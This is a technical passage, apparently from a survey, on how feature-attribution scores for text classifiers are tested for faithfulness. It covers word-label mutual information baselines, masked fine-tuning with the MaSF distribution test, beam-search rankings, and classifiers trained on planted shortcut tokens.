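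## Word-label mutual information as a ranking that ignores the model

In the first version of their paper, from October 2021, Madsen and colleagues scored each word by the mutual information between its presence in a text and the text's label, calculated over the dataset. They used this ranking as a second control alongside random masking. The score is calculated without the classifier, so it cannot explain the classifier, even if it does well in the masking test.

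### Working out the score

The formula comes from feature selection, where someone building a text classifier wants to keep only the most useful words. Stanford NLP's *Mutual information*, part of a textbook that Madsen and colleagues cite, divides the documents into four groups, by whether they contain the word ($w=1$ or 0) and whether they belong to the class ($c=1$ or 0):

$$I=\sum_{w,c}\frac{N_{wc}}{N}\,\log_2\frac{N\,N_{wc}}{N_{w\cdot}\,N_{\cdot c}}$$

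$N_{wc}$ is the number of documents in a group, $N$ is the number of all documents, and a dot in a subscript means summing over that position. Suppose "excellent" occurs in 30 of 50 positive reviews and in 5 of 50 negative ones. If the word had nothing to do with the label, we would expect 17.5 of its 35 reviews to be positive and 17.5 to be negative.

| Group | Reviews | Expected if unrelated | Contribution (bits) |
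|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with "excellent" | 30 | 17.5 | +0.233 |
| Negative, with "excellent" | 5 | 17.5 | −0.090 |
| Positive, without it | 20 | 32.5 | −0.140 |
| Negative, without it | 45 | 32.5 | +0.211 |

The first contribution is $0.30\times\log_2(30/17.5)$, and the others follow the same pattern. They add up to 0.214, or about 0.21 bits.

Measuring how much the word reduces uncertainty about the label gives the same answer. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the label starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Among the 35 reviews with "excellent", 30 are positive, which leaves 0.59 bits. Among the 65 without it, 20 are positive, which leaves 0.89 bits. The weighted average is 0.79 bits, so the word removes 0.21 bits. The reduction can range from 0 bits, for a word equally common in positive and negative reviews, to 1 bit, for a word found in every positive review and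 no negative one.

Scores from different datasets aren't comparable. Stanford NLP gives the example of the word "export" and the class "poultry" in 801,948 news articles. "Export" occurs in 49 of the 190 poultry articles, or 26%, and in only 3.4% of the rest, yet its score is 0.00011 bits. The score is this low because so few articles are about poultry that the uncertainty about the class is only about 0.003 bits to begin with. This doesn't affect the ranking, which only compares words within one dataset.

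When there are more than two classes, a word has a score for each class. Madsen and colleagues averaged these scores, because using the score for each text's own class would have leaked the label through the choice of which words to mask. With two classes, averaging changes nothing, because every text that isn't negative is positive and a word therefore has the same score for both classes.

### One score per word

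"Excellent" gets 0.21 bits in both "an excellent film" and "far from excellent", because the formula includes neither the text being explained nor the model's output $f$. The text only determines which words are ranked. Two classifiers that disagree about every review would get identical explanations, and so would a classifier that labels every review "positive".

Mutual information does not show which label a word favors, so "dull" would also get 0.21 if it had the counts of "excellent" with the labels swapped. Masking words by this ranking therefore removes evidence for both labels, much as masking by an absolute score does.

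The mutual-information ranking benefits when several words indicate the same label. In the review with "great" and "really liked", word counts give "liked" a high score even if the classifier relies on "great" alone. Masking both words at once leaves a retrained classifier with less evidence of the label.

### The 2021 comparison

Madsen and colleagues found that once more than about 20% of tokens were masked, the word-label ranking often identified relevant tokens about as well as the attributions did. They showed this with masking curves and did not calculate a RACU for the ranking.

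The finding fits with another of theirs, that attributions often work best for the top 20% of tokens. Attributions seem to improve on word counts mostly within that fifth, which is about 36 tokens in an average IMDB review and four in an average SST sentence. People who read explanations usually look at only a handful of highlighted words, so a tie further down the ranking matters less to them.

The comparison also somewhat favored the word-label ranking. The attributions explained the correct label, so their masks could leak it and keep performance up, which counted against them. The word-label ranking takes its words from one list for all texts, so it can't leak the label this way. It also has an advantage with redundant words, so the attributions may be somewhat better even where the two tie.

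The 2022 version of the paper no longer evaluates this ranking, but the code still offers it. The catalogue entry at Ecosyste.ms lists "mutual-information" as an option for the importance measure. Dropping the evaluation was a loss, because random masking is a weak baseline and a ranking by word counts is a stronger one that takes almost no computation.

### Why beating random is not enough

The 2021 result supports an argument that applies to any masking test with a random control:

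1. Word-label mutual information is calculated from texts and labels alone.
2. In many datasets some single words predict the label, and this score ranks them at the top.
3. A classifier that does well on such a dataset relies at least partly on those words.
4. Masking them therefore hurts the classifier more than masking random words.
5. So a ranking can beat random without using the model, and beating random does not by itself show that a score depends on the model.

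A forecaster who predicts warm weather every July will beat random forecasts in the same way, without ever looking at the sky.

The first premise is true by construction, and news articles provide good evidence for the second. For the class "UK", Stanford NLP reports high scores for "london", "uk" and "british", while "peripherals" and "tonight" rank near the bottom. One simple classifier reached its best performance with ten words selected from a vocabulary of 132,776.

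*Competency Problems* (2021) assumes that in a real test of language understanding, no single feature should carry information about the label. "Amazing" may well correlate with positive reviews, but on this view the correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word and reveals little about whether a machine understands language. The paper tests datasets for departures from this ideal by plotting each word's number of occurrences against the probability of the label given the word. Film reviews are far from the ideal. In a dataset that met it exactly, every word-label score would be zero and the ranking would be random, so the second premise would fail and beating random would be more impressive.

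The third premise is the weakest, because a classifier can do well by other means. It matters less with retraining, because it is then enough that a classifier retrained without the words does worse. The argument is therefore stronger for ROAR than for masking words in the input to an unchanged model.

### An ignored word and an exclusive-or

Suppose a classifier has learned to rely on "loved" and "dull", and its output stays the same whatever word replaces "excellent". The slopes at that position are zero, so the gradient score and IG are zero too, but the word-label score is still 0.21. Without retraining, masking "excellent" doesn't change the output, and a random ranking that selects "loved" will score better than the word-label ranking. With retraining, the new classifiers may well use "excellent", and the word-label ranking then gets credit for a word that the original classifier never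 relied on.

Word counts can also miss words that the model needs. Take a dataset of four sentences, all equally frequent, which describe a film as "good", "not good", "bad" or "not bad". The label is negative when exactly one of the words "not" and "bad" is present, which logicians call an exclusive-or. Half the sentences with "not" are negative, and so are half the sentences without it, so its mutual information with the label is

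$$I=1-\left(\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times1\right)=0$$

The same is true of "bad". Together the two words determine the label, which removes the full bit of uncertainty. If either word is hidden, a classifier can only guess, yet the word-label ranking ranks both equal with "the" and "film".

Gradients do better here, but not always. Let $n$ be 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise, let $b$ do the same for "bad", and let the model's output for "negative" be

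$$f(n,b)=n+b-2nb$$

This gives the right answer for all four sentences. For "not bad", where $n=b=1$, the slopes are $1-2b=-1$ and $1-2n=-1$. The gradient score is 1 for each word, as it should be. IG with a reference input of zeros averages the slope $1-2\alpha$ along the path, and that average is zero:

$$\int_0^1(1-2\alpha)\,d\alpha=0$$

So IG gives both words a score of zero, although deleting either one would flip the prediction. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because $f$ is 0 at both the reference and the sentence, so the scores only have to sum to zero. For "not good", IG correctly gives "not" a score of 1. The word-label score is zero in every sentence.

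Real language is less balanced, and "not" probably has some small score in most collections of reviews. A course notebook by Potts (2022) gives a milder case that uses numbers instead of words. Potts generated 5,000 artificial examples with five features, two of them uninformative, and trained a small network that got 86% of the test examples right.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
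| Mutual information with the label | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average IG | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The second feature has a seventh of the first one's mutual information but slightly more IG than the first. Most likely it helps the network mainly in combination with the others, which a score for single features can't measure. Potts did not mask the features, however, so the notebook doesn't show how much the network depends on each. The scores agree about the two useless features.

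### When a gradient score only matches word counts

A gradient score that beats random but not the word-label ranking may still be faithful. If the model relies on exactly the words that predict the label, a faithful score will rank those words first, so the two rankings will mask nearly the same tokens and perform about equally well. But an unfaithful score can produce the same curve. For example, words that predict a label might tend to have large embeddings, and input times gradient or IG could then rank them highly almost regardless of how the classifier uses them.

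The masking curve cannot distinguish between these, and it gives no reason to prefer the gradient score to a table of word counts. For someone who only wants to know which words matter in a dataset, the table is enough and takes far less computing time. IG took about two thirds of all the computing time in Madsen and colleagues' experiments.

A sharper test would use the tokens on which the two rankings disagree. One run would mask words that the gradient score ranks high and the word counts rank low, such as "not" in the example above. A second run would mask an equal number of words ranked the opposite way, with the classifier unchanged in both runs. If masking the first set hurts the classifier's performance more, the gradient score contains information that the counts lack.

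Even if gradient scores clearly beat word counts, that wouldn't prove the extra information is about this particular model. Word counts ignore context, and gradients from a different classifier trained on the same texts might capture enough context to beat them too.

### Word statistics as the right answer

Word statistics can also serve as the standard that attributions ought to match, which is almost the reverse of their role as a control. Bartička (2023), in *Attribution Methods for Explaining Transformers*, a Czech master's thesis, did this with articles from the Czech News Agency. Each article belongs to one or more categories and comes with keywords that someone had added by hand. To find out which keywords go with which category, Bartička used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

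$$\text{pmi}(c,k)=\log_2\frac{p(c,k)}{p(c)\,p(k)}=\log_2\frac{p(c\mid k)}{p(c)}$$

PMI is computed for a single combination, here of a class $c$ and a keyword $k$. Mutual information is the average of PMI over all combinations, each weighted by how often it occurs. For "excellent" and "positive", PMI is $\log_2(0.857/0.5)$, or 0.78 bits. PMI is not weighted by how common a word is, so a misspelling that occurs once in the 100 reviews, in a positive one, has a PMI of 1 bit, more than "excellent", although its mutual information is only 0.01 bits.

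Bartička kept the keywords with a PMI of at least 2, meaning that the keyword makes the category at least four times as likely. That left 6,730 pairs of category and keyword, all of which counted equally. The measure is the share of a text's keyword positions that an attribution places among its top 5, 10 or 15 tokens. It covers only correct predictions with a probability of at least 0.6. These are the shares for the top 5, in per cent, averaged over five trained copies of each model:

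| Model | Random | Gradient | Input times gradient | IG (50 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czert | 5.7 | 16.9 | 12.5 | 25.6 |
| MiniLMv2 | 10.4 | 19.1 | 18.6 | 29.5 |
| small-e-czech | 5.4 | 16.4 | 15.0 | 28.6 |

Every method beat random rankings on every model, and IG did best by a clear margin. Two details of the set-up favour IG a little. First, Bartička's gradient score averages the slopes across the embedding instead of taking their norm, so positive and negative slopes can cancel. Second, Bartička chose IG's reference input for each model by its results on this same measure. In a trial with three copies of MiniLMv2, a reference input of padding tokens gave 29.7% and one of zeros gave 27.2%.

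A PMI cut-off of 2 can admit weak keywords for small categories and exclude every keyword for large ones. By the counts in Stanford NLP's example, "export" and "poultry" have a PMI of 2.9, so "export" would count as a keyword for poultry, though only 49 of the 27,701 articles that contain it are about poultry. PMI also can't exceed $\log_2(1/p(c))$, so no word can reach 2 for a category that covers more than a quarter of the documents. This ceiling is probably why Bartička found that a slightly higher cut-off, at the 75th percentile of 2.15, would have removed every keyword from one large category.

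A more basic problem is that sorting the keywords by PMI would get the best possible score on this measure without using a model. The measure assumes that the classifier relied on the words associated with a category. Bartička acknowledges that agreement with such annotations doesn't show this. Restricting the test to confident, correct predictions makes the assumption more reasonable, but it could still be false.

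Still, IG has no access to the keyword list, yet on Czert and small-e-czech it finds keywords four or five times as often as chance, so the information must come from somewhere in the model. It might come from the trained classifier, or partly from the embeddings, which Bartička suspects are larger for important words. Embedding size can't fully explain the result, because multiplying the gradient by the input lowered the scores on all three models. But the measure has the same weakness as retraining, because it doesn't reward an attribution for exposing an odd cue, such as the sports desk's initials when a classifier uses them to recognise sports reports.

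## Masking without retraining

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar answer the objection that retraining tests a different classifier from the one in use. They train one classifier to handle masked text from the start, then use it for the predictions, the token scores and the masking test.

### Masked fine-tuning

Pretraining for models like RoBERTa typically masks only 12% or 15% of a text, whereas a masking test masks up to 100%. Fine-tuning on unmasked texts worsens this mismatch, because the model is likely to lose what it had learned about the mask token.

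Madsen, Reddy and Chandar therefore mask part of the fine-tuning data. For every second text in a training batch, they draw a masking rate $r$ evenly from 0 to 100% and mask each token with probability $r$. At a rate of 40%, a sentence of 20 tokens has about eight tokens masked at random. The other half of the batch stays unmasked, so the classifier also learns the ordinary task. They decide when to stop training by using two copies of a held-back set of texts, one masked and one unmasked.

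Hase and colleagues had already added masked copies to the training data, but their copies keep exactly 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Drawing the masking rate from the whole range instead covers every point on a masking curve.

Masking half of the training texts did not lower performance on whole texts, on average over 16 datasets, but masking all of them did and often made training unstable. Masked fine-tuning also needs roughly twice as many passes through the data, and RoBERTa-large sometimes failed to learn bAbI-2 and bAbI-3 when trained this way.

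### Is the masked text familiar now?

When every token is masked, the input tells a classifier only the length of the text, so the best it can do is always predict the most common label. Ordinary fine-tuned classifiers did worse than this baseline, which means that the mask tokens pushed them towards particular wrong answers. Classifiers trained with masked fine-tuning matched the baseline.

This check is useful but weak. It covers only the last point on the curve. It is also of little use on SST2, where the most common label is right 51% of the time, because a classifier that always predicted the other label when it saw mask tokens would still get about half the sentences right. In SNLI, the hypothesis stays visible, so a good classifier should do far better than always predicting the most common label.

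For the points in between, nobody knows what performance to expect. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar turn to a statistical test called MaSF, which uses the numbers inside the model instead of its answers:

1. Run the classifier on held-back texts, masked at random as in training. At each layer, record every internal number, keeping only its largest value over all the token positions.
2. Do the same for a test text, masked according to an attribution.
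3. For each number, count how often the held-back texts gave a value at least as extreme. This share is a p-value, and a small one means that the value is unusual.
4. Combine the p-values into one for the text, and then into one for the whole test set. Below 5%, reject the assumption that the masked texts are in distribution.

The last step needs care, because a model has thousands of internal numbers and a 5% threshold for each would flag hundreds of them by chance. One of the formulas that MaSF uses, Simes's method, sorts $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and takes

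$$\min_i \frac{N}{i}\,q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the $i$-th smallest. The p-values 0.01, 0.4 and 0.6 combine to 0.03. With a hundred values instead of three, a single 0.01 would no longer count as evidence of anything.

They run the test separately for each attribution. A sentence missing exactly its sentiment words might be unlike the training data even for a classifier trained on random masks.

Classifiers with masked fine-tuning passed with a few exceptions, such as bAbI-2 at 100% masking. Ordinary classifiers failed on most datasets, though not on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. BoolQ has only 7,542 training texts, perhaps too few for the model to lose what it had learned about mask tokens.

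A pass doesn't prove that masked text is in distribution, because that is the test's null hypothesis and a high p-value only means that the data don't contradict it. Eleven heads in 20 tosses, for example, are compatible with a fair coin, but also with one that lands heads 55% of the time. MaSF also keeps only the largest value over all positions, so it could miss a change that doesn't affect the largest values. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar acknowledge that one can only keep validating with further tests. They are a little quick to attribute the failure on bAbI-2 to the small number of fully masked texts in the held-back set, but the 100%-masked check supports their explanation.

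### The same scores with and without a sign

The experiments cover RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters), 16 datasets, nine scores and five random seeds. They need 160 classifiers with masked fine-tuning, compared with 3,040 for the retraining experiments, which used eight of the same datasets. As in Recursive ROAR, each step masks 10% of the tokens and recomputes the scores on the rest. IG uses 20 points and a reference input of zeros.

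These are the RACU values for RoBERTa-base, in per cent, next to those from retraining:

| Score | SST2 | SST2, retrained | bAbI-2 | bAbI-2, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ($L_2$ norm) | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Gradient ($L_1$ norm) | 40.3 | – | 96.3 | – |
| Input times gradient, signed | −12.2 | – | 65.7 | – |
| Input times gradient, absolute | 23.5 | 18.6 | 92.0 | 48.1 |
| IG, signed | 105.6 | – | 136.3 | – |
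| IG, absolute | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | – | 136.0 | – |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 54.9 | – | 96.3 | – |
| Beam search | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

On SST2, dropping the sign lowers the result for IG from 105.6 to 45.3 and raises the result for input times gradient from −12.2 to 23.5. Someone who tested only signed scores would conclude that input times gradient is worse than random and that IG is better than should be possible.

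RACU can exceed 100% because its denominator treats performance on fully masked text as the worst case. That would be right if masking only removed information, but masking by a signed ranking can also mislead the classifier. In the positive review with "great" acting and a "dull" plot, a signed ranking masks "great" first, and the classifier then predicts "negative". Performance can therefore drop well below its level on fully masked text.

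On SST2, the signed IG curve lies on average 31.8 points below the random curve, which lies about 30.1 points above the fully masked performance. The first gap is 105.6% of the second. Beam search lies 56.4 points below the random curve. If accuracy on fully masked sentences is 51%, beam search's average accuracy is about 25%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Signed and absolute scores effectively have different scales. With steps of 10%, a ranking that only removes information could reach about 93% on SST2, while one that sent accuracy to zero at the first step and held it there until the last token would reach about 245%. Absolute scores can also slightly exceed 100%, as input times gradient does on bAbI-3 (101.2%), probably because masking a person's latest move leaves an earlier one in the story, and the classifier then answers with the old location. Because the scales differ, Madsen,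 Reddy and Chandar also report the plain area, and they leave it to the reader to decide whether comparing signed and absolute scores is fair.

To judge whether IG is worth its extra computation, the gradient score should be compared with absolute IG rather than signed IG, because the gradient score is a norm and has no sign. On SST2, that means comparing its 40.4 with 45.3 for absolute IG, not with 105.6 for signed IG. With RoBERTa-base, signed IG beats the gradient score on 15 of the 16 datasets, but absolute IG beats it on only seven, one of them by 0.1. With RoBERTa-large, absolute IG leads on most datasets, including SST2 (51.6 against 32.4). IG may well have a real advantage on the larger model, but nearly all of its apparent advantage on the smaller one comes from the sign.

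The sign of an IG score still gives information about the model, such as that "dull" counts against a prediction, and a user who wants that information has good reason to prefer signed IG. But when a paper ranks a norm below signed IG, the result mostly reflects the fact that norms are never negative.

**Why the sign hurts input times gradient.** Madsen, Reddy and Chandar find this score's poor results surprising, since IG is nearly the same formula averaged along a path. With RoBERTa-base, its absolute form beats its signed form on all 16 datasets. One possible explanation is that input times gradient measures what happens when a token's embedding gets slightly longer, which can have the opposite sign from removing the token. Take a model with one input:

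$$f(x)=x\,(1.8-x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 0.81 at $x=0.9$, then falls slightly to 0.80 at $x=1$. Setting $x$ from 1 to 0 would lower the output by 0.80, which is also the IG score. The slope at $x=1$ is −0.2, so input times gradient is −0.2. A signed ranking would put this input at the bottom, to be masked last, while an absolute ranking would give it some weight.

The test recomputes the scores at every step, so the score could do worse than random only if such errors persisted for the same tokens. Nobody has checked whether this happens in RoBERTa.

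Many papers don't state which convention they use, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar complain that one often has to read the code to find out. Sarpong and Commey describe the removal test as ranking by magnitude, which is the absolute convention. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), on detecting dementia from language, uses both, averaging each word's scores over all its occurrences once with their signs and once as absolute values. A word that scores +0.3 in one place and −0.3 in another has a signed average of 0 and an absolute average of 0.3, so the signed average alone would make it look irrelevant.

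### Higher scores than with retraining

Every value in the table is higher than its retrained counterpart, where one exists. In *How Do We Explain AI and Ensure the Explanation Is True?*, a plain-language account of the work, Madsen says the improvement is often between two and five times. That is roughly true of absolute IG on bAbI-2 and on the diabetes notes, where it rises from 26.1 to 90.5, but not on IMDB, where it rises from 35.1 to 35.4. The most striking change is on bAbI-3, from −27.9 to 100.9, which fits the suspicion that IG had found the answers in those stories but class leakage hid its success. Without retraining, no classifier can learn the label from the positions of the masks.

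Leakage may not be the only explanation. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest that gradients also become more faithful when a model is robust to missing words, as earlier work on images had found for other kinds of robustness. They can't test this directly. The obvious control is the same masking test on an ordinary classifier, but masked text is out of distribution for it, so the result would mean little. The claim that masked fine-tuning makes gradient scores more faithful, and not just easier to measure, remains a plausible guess.

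### Leave-one-out and beam search

Two of the scores in the table use no gradients. Leave-one-out masks a single token, records how far the output for the label falls, puts the token back and moves on to the next:

$$\text{leave-one-out}_t=f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{x}\text{ with token }t\text{ masked})$$

Masking one word at a time works poorly when several words support the same label. Removing any one of them changes the model's output little, so they all get low scores.

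Beam search comes from Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They ask why anyone should invent a formula for importance and then test it for comprehensiveness, when one could simply look for the ranking with the highest comprehensiveness. Trying every ranking is hopeless, as a sentence of 19 words has about $1.2\times10^{17}$ of them. But comprehensiveness is a sum over masking steps, so even an unfinished ranking has a partial total:

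1. Try each token as the first to remove, and keep the $B$ best choices.
2. Extend each of these by every remaining token, and keep the $B$ best of the longer rankings.
3. Continue until the rankings are complete, and take the best.

Zhou and Shah ran a beam search with $B=100$ on SST sentences, using an ordinary RoBERTa classifier and deleting words instead of masking them. The search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, against 0.525 for IG, 0.509 for leave-one-out, 0.327 for the gradient score and 0.218 for random. The gradient score is again a norm, so part of IG's lead over it may come from IG's scores being signed. The search took 4.4 seconds, but with $B=1$ it took 0.4 seconds and still reached 0.717.

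Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, so a ranking built to maximize comprehensiveness might be good at nothing else. Zhou and Shah therefore tried several other measures, including the share of words that must be removed before the prediction flips. That share was 25% for beam search, 40% for IG, 55% for the gradient score and 72% for random. They also shuffled the rankings with random noise, reasoning that a ranking that exploits quirks of particular word combinations should do much worse when the order changes a little. Beam search got worse slightly faster than the others but stayed ahead.

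This is decent evidence, but all of these measures delete words from the input of a classifier that never trained on such texts. Hase and colleagues tested a random search that keeps the best of many random sets of tokens. On BoolQ, it reached a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points with an ordinary classifier, but only 31.6 with one that had trained on masked text. When inputs are unfamiliar, it is easier to find some set of tokens whose removal sends the model's confidence to an extreme. Part of what a search finds on an ordinary classifier is therefore just the classifier's odd response to damaged text. Masked fine-tuning addresses this problem, which Zhou and Shah set aside as a separate question.

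Beam search with $B=10$ gets the highest values in the table on both datasets when the classifier has had masked fine-tuning, but its running time grows with the square of the text's length. On bAbI-2 with RoBERTa-base it took 21 hours, compared with 39 minutes for leave-one-out, 10 minutes for IG and 2 minutes for the gradient score. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did not run it on IMDB, bAbI-3 or the hospital notes because the texts are too long.

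### Does a masking test favor scores that use masks?

Leave-one-out and beam search calculate their scores by masking tokens, and the test evaluates those scores the same way, so we would expect both methods to do well.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar accept that the result is expected, but they don't regard it as a bias, because they define importance by the effect of masking. Leave-one-out measures such an effect directly, whereas a gradient only estimates it from very small changes. The masked inputs that leave-one-out uses would be out of distribution for an ordinary classifier, but masked fine-tuning removes that problem. On this view, mask-based scores do better because they measure importance better.

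I find the reply sound if one accepts the definition, but we learn less from a score's success on a test the more closely its formula matches that test. Zhou and Shah prove an extreme case. If the test is whether removing the single top-ranked word flips the prediction, leave-one-out is the best possible score by construction, so no experiment is necessary. Beam search would likewise be the best possible score for comprehensiveness if the search were perfect. For someone who means something other than the effect of masking by "what the model relied on", a high value for beam search is only weak evidence that it found what the model relied on.

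This advantage does not always hold. Leave-one-out masks one token at a time and the test masks many, so the two can give different results. On bAbI-2, absolute leave-one-out only ties with the gradient score at 96.3, and signed IG does about as well as signed leave-one-out (136.3 and 136.0). Beam search can also do worse than leave-one-out, because it discards rankings that look poor early on. On BoolQ it scores 261, compared with 323 for signed leave-one-out.

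The objection does not apply to the comparison between the gradient score and IG, since neither uses mask tokens here. Beam search is perhaps more useful as a reference point than as a competing method, because it gives some idea of what a signed ranking can achieve on a given classifier. The area for signed IG is 56% of the area for beam search on SST2 and 98% on bAbI-2. These percentages are easier to interpret than a RACU of 105.6 or 136.3. IG has almost no room to improve on bAbI-2, but on SST2 it misses nearly half of the area that a better ranking would achieve.

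### A condition on the model, and text generators

The method answers the objection about testing a different model only for classifiers that had masked fine-tuning before deployment. If a company already runs an ordinary classifier and fine-tunes a second one with masks to test the first one's explanations, it is still testing a different model. The two may rely on different words even if they are equally accurate. Training with masks teaches a classifier to use the adjectives when the director's name is missing, which an ordinary classifier may never have learned to do. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar list the need to consider explanations before training the model as a significant limitation.

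Later work also trains models on altered inputs. *F-Fidelity* (2024) uses fine-tuning to make altered inputs less unfamiliar to the model, and applies this to several kinds of data besides text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* moves masking from fine-tuning into the original training. Its model, Steerling-8B, writes text by filling in masked positions, and each block of training text has its own masking rate, drawn evenly from 0 to 100%. The model therefore learns that a mask token means there is no information at that position, and inputs with masked words are ordinary for it. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

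Most text generators predict each token from the ones before it, and their training doesn't normally include a mask token. To get around this, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest masking random input tokens during an extra round of training, converting the generator into a masked model, or stating in the prompt that a certain marker stands for redacted text. They leave all three to future work.

In the meantime, researchers use substitutes. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the top-scored tokens with whitespace. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces a word with a mask token and states that this introduces no out-of-distribution artifacts. The RoBERTa experiments cast doubt on this as a general claim, because ordinary fine-tuning made mask tokens a problem even though RoBERTa had trained on them.

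The checks would also need replacements. Free-text output has no most common label to compare with a fully masked prompt. MaSF requires held-back texts from the same distribution as the training data, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model. Performance is easier to measure because, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar point out, overlap with a reference answer could replace accuracy.

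## Tests where the right answer is known

In masking tests, researchers infer what a model relied on from how much masking harms its predictions. They can instead design the training data so that the model has to use certain words, then check where an attribution ranks those words. They can also train the model on data with nothing to learn, in which case no word or position should rank first more often than expected by chance.

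### Planting words that decide the label

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, give an example of why tests with a known right answer are useful. When BERT classifies a sentence about a film, the token "eastwood" gets the highest gradient score, the lowest input-times-gradient score and a middling IG score. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on famous names can't tell from these scores whether it does.

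They therefore built classifiers that rely on words of their choosing. They sampled texts from a real dataset, inserted invented words such as "#0" and "#1" at random positions, and set the label by the inserted words, whatever the rest of the text said. These extra texts made each dataset 20% larger. The inserted words form a shortcut, a simple rule that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. There were three kinds:

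- **Single token.** "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same two words determine the label, but only if a third special word is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both words are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-word shortcuts imitate ratings like "3 out of 10", where the "3" alone means little. Real classifiers of film reviews have learned to use such ratings. Bastings and colleagues also put only one of the two words into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so a classifier that looked for just one of the words would make mistakes on those texts.

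Two checks confirm that the classifiers learned the shortcuts. On test sets where every text contains the shortcut, they classified at least 99.7% of texts correctly. Classifiers trained on the original data got 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts indicates the label. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

The second check is needed because a classifier may not use a cue even when the cue correlates perfectly with the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined an earlier test with pictures of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the animal. A classifier could reach high accuracy from either the animal or the background alone, so nobody knew which one an attribution should highlight. To avoid this problem, they reassign the labels at random before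 planting the cue. If each label in a two-class problem keeps its original value with probability $r$, a classifier that ignores the cue can expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$, so any accuracy clearly above that must come from the cue.

### Precision by chance

Bastings and colleagues score a ranking by its precision. If a text contains $k$ planted tokens, precision is the share of the $k$ top-ranked tokens that are planted ones. A random ranking of $n$ tokens puts any given planted token among the top $k$ with probability $k/n$, so it finds $k\times k/n$ of them on average, and its expected precision is

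$$\frac{1}{k}\times k\times\frac{k}{n}=\frac{k}{n}$$

If a text of 20 tokens contains two planted ones, a random ranking is equally likely to put any of the 190 possible pairs in the top two places. One pair consists of both planted tokens (0.5%), 36 pairs contain exactly one (18.9%), and the other 153 contain neither (80.5%). The expected precision is $0.005\times1+0.189\times\tfrac12\approx0.10$, or $2/20$.

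Their other measure, the mean rank, is how far down the ranking one must go to find all the planted tokens. If $k$ tokens are planted in a text of $n$ tokens, the last of them appears at position $k(n+1)/(k+1)$ on average in a random ranking. In a text of 20 tokens, that is position 10.5 for one planted token and 14 for two.

The random rankings in the experiment scored close to these values, with a precision of 0.06 to 0.10 on SST2 sentences and at most 0.01 on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long.

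### Opposite results for two classifiers

Bastings and colleagues tested an LSTM and BERT on SST2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. These are the precisions on the film reviews, with IG explaining the logit:

| Model | Score | SST2, single | SST2, context | SST2, pair | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Random | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
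| LSTM | Gradient ($L_2$ norm) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | Input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM | IG from zeros | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | IG from unknown-word tokens | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| BERT | Gradient ($L_2$ norm) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT | Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
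| BERT | IG from zeros | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT | IG from mask tokens | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT | IG from padding tokens | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

Every score has higher precision than a random ranking, but random precision is so low here that beating it shows little. On IMDB with a single planted token, IG from padding tokens reaches a precision of 0.28, dozens of times the chance value, yet it fails to rank that one decisive token first in 72% of the reviews.

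The plain gradient score is nearly perfect on BERT. On the LSTM, it gets about 0.50 with both two-word shortcuts, the score a ranking would get if it found one planted token and missed the other. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry a token's numbers past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. Each value comes from a single trained classifier, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance. But on BERT, the gradient score beat every version of IG by a wide margin in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. In the ninth, a single planted token on IMDB, IG from mask tokens tied with it at 0.99.

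The reference input greatly affects IG's precision on BERT. On IMDB with a single planted token, precision was 0.28 when the reference was padding tokens, 0.59 when it was zeros and 0.99 when it was mask tokens. Using 1,000 points on the path instead of 100 made almost no difference, so trying another reference input is a better first step towards improving IG scores on BERT than adding points.

### First or last

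On toxic comments with a single planted token, input times gradient on BERT has a higher precision than a random ranking (0.41 against 0.03) but a worse mean rank (33 against 27).

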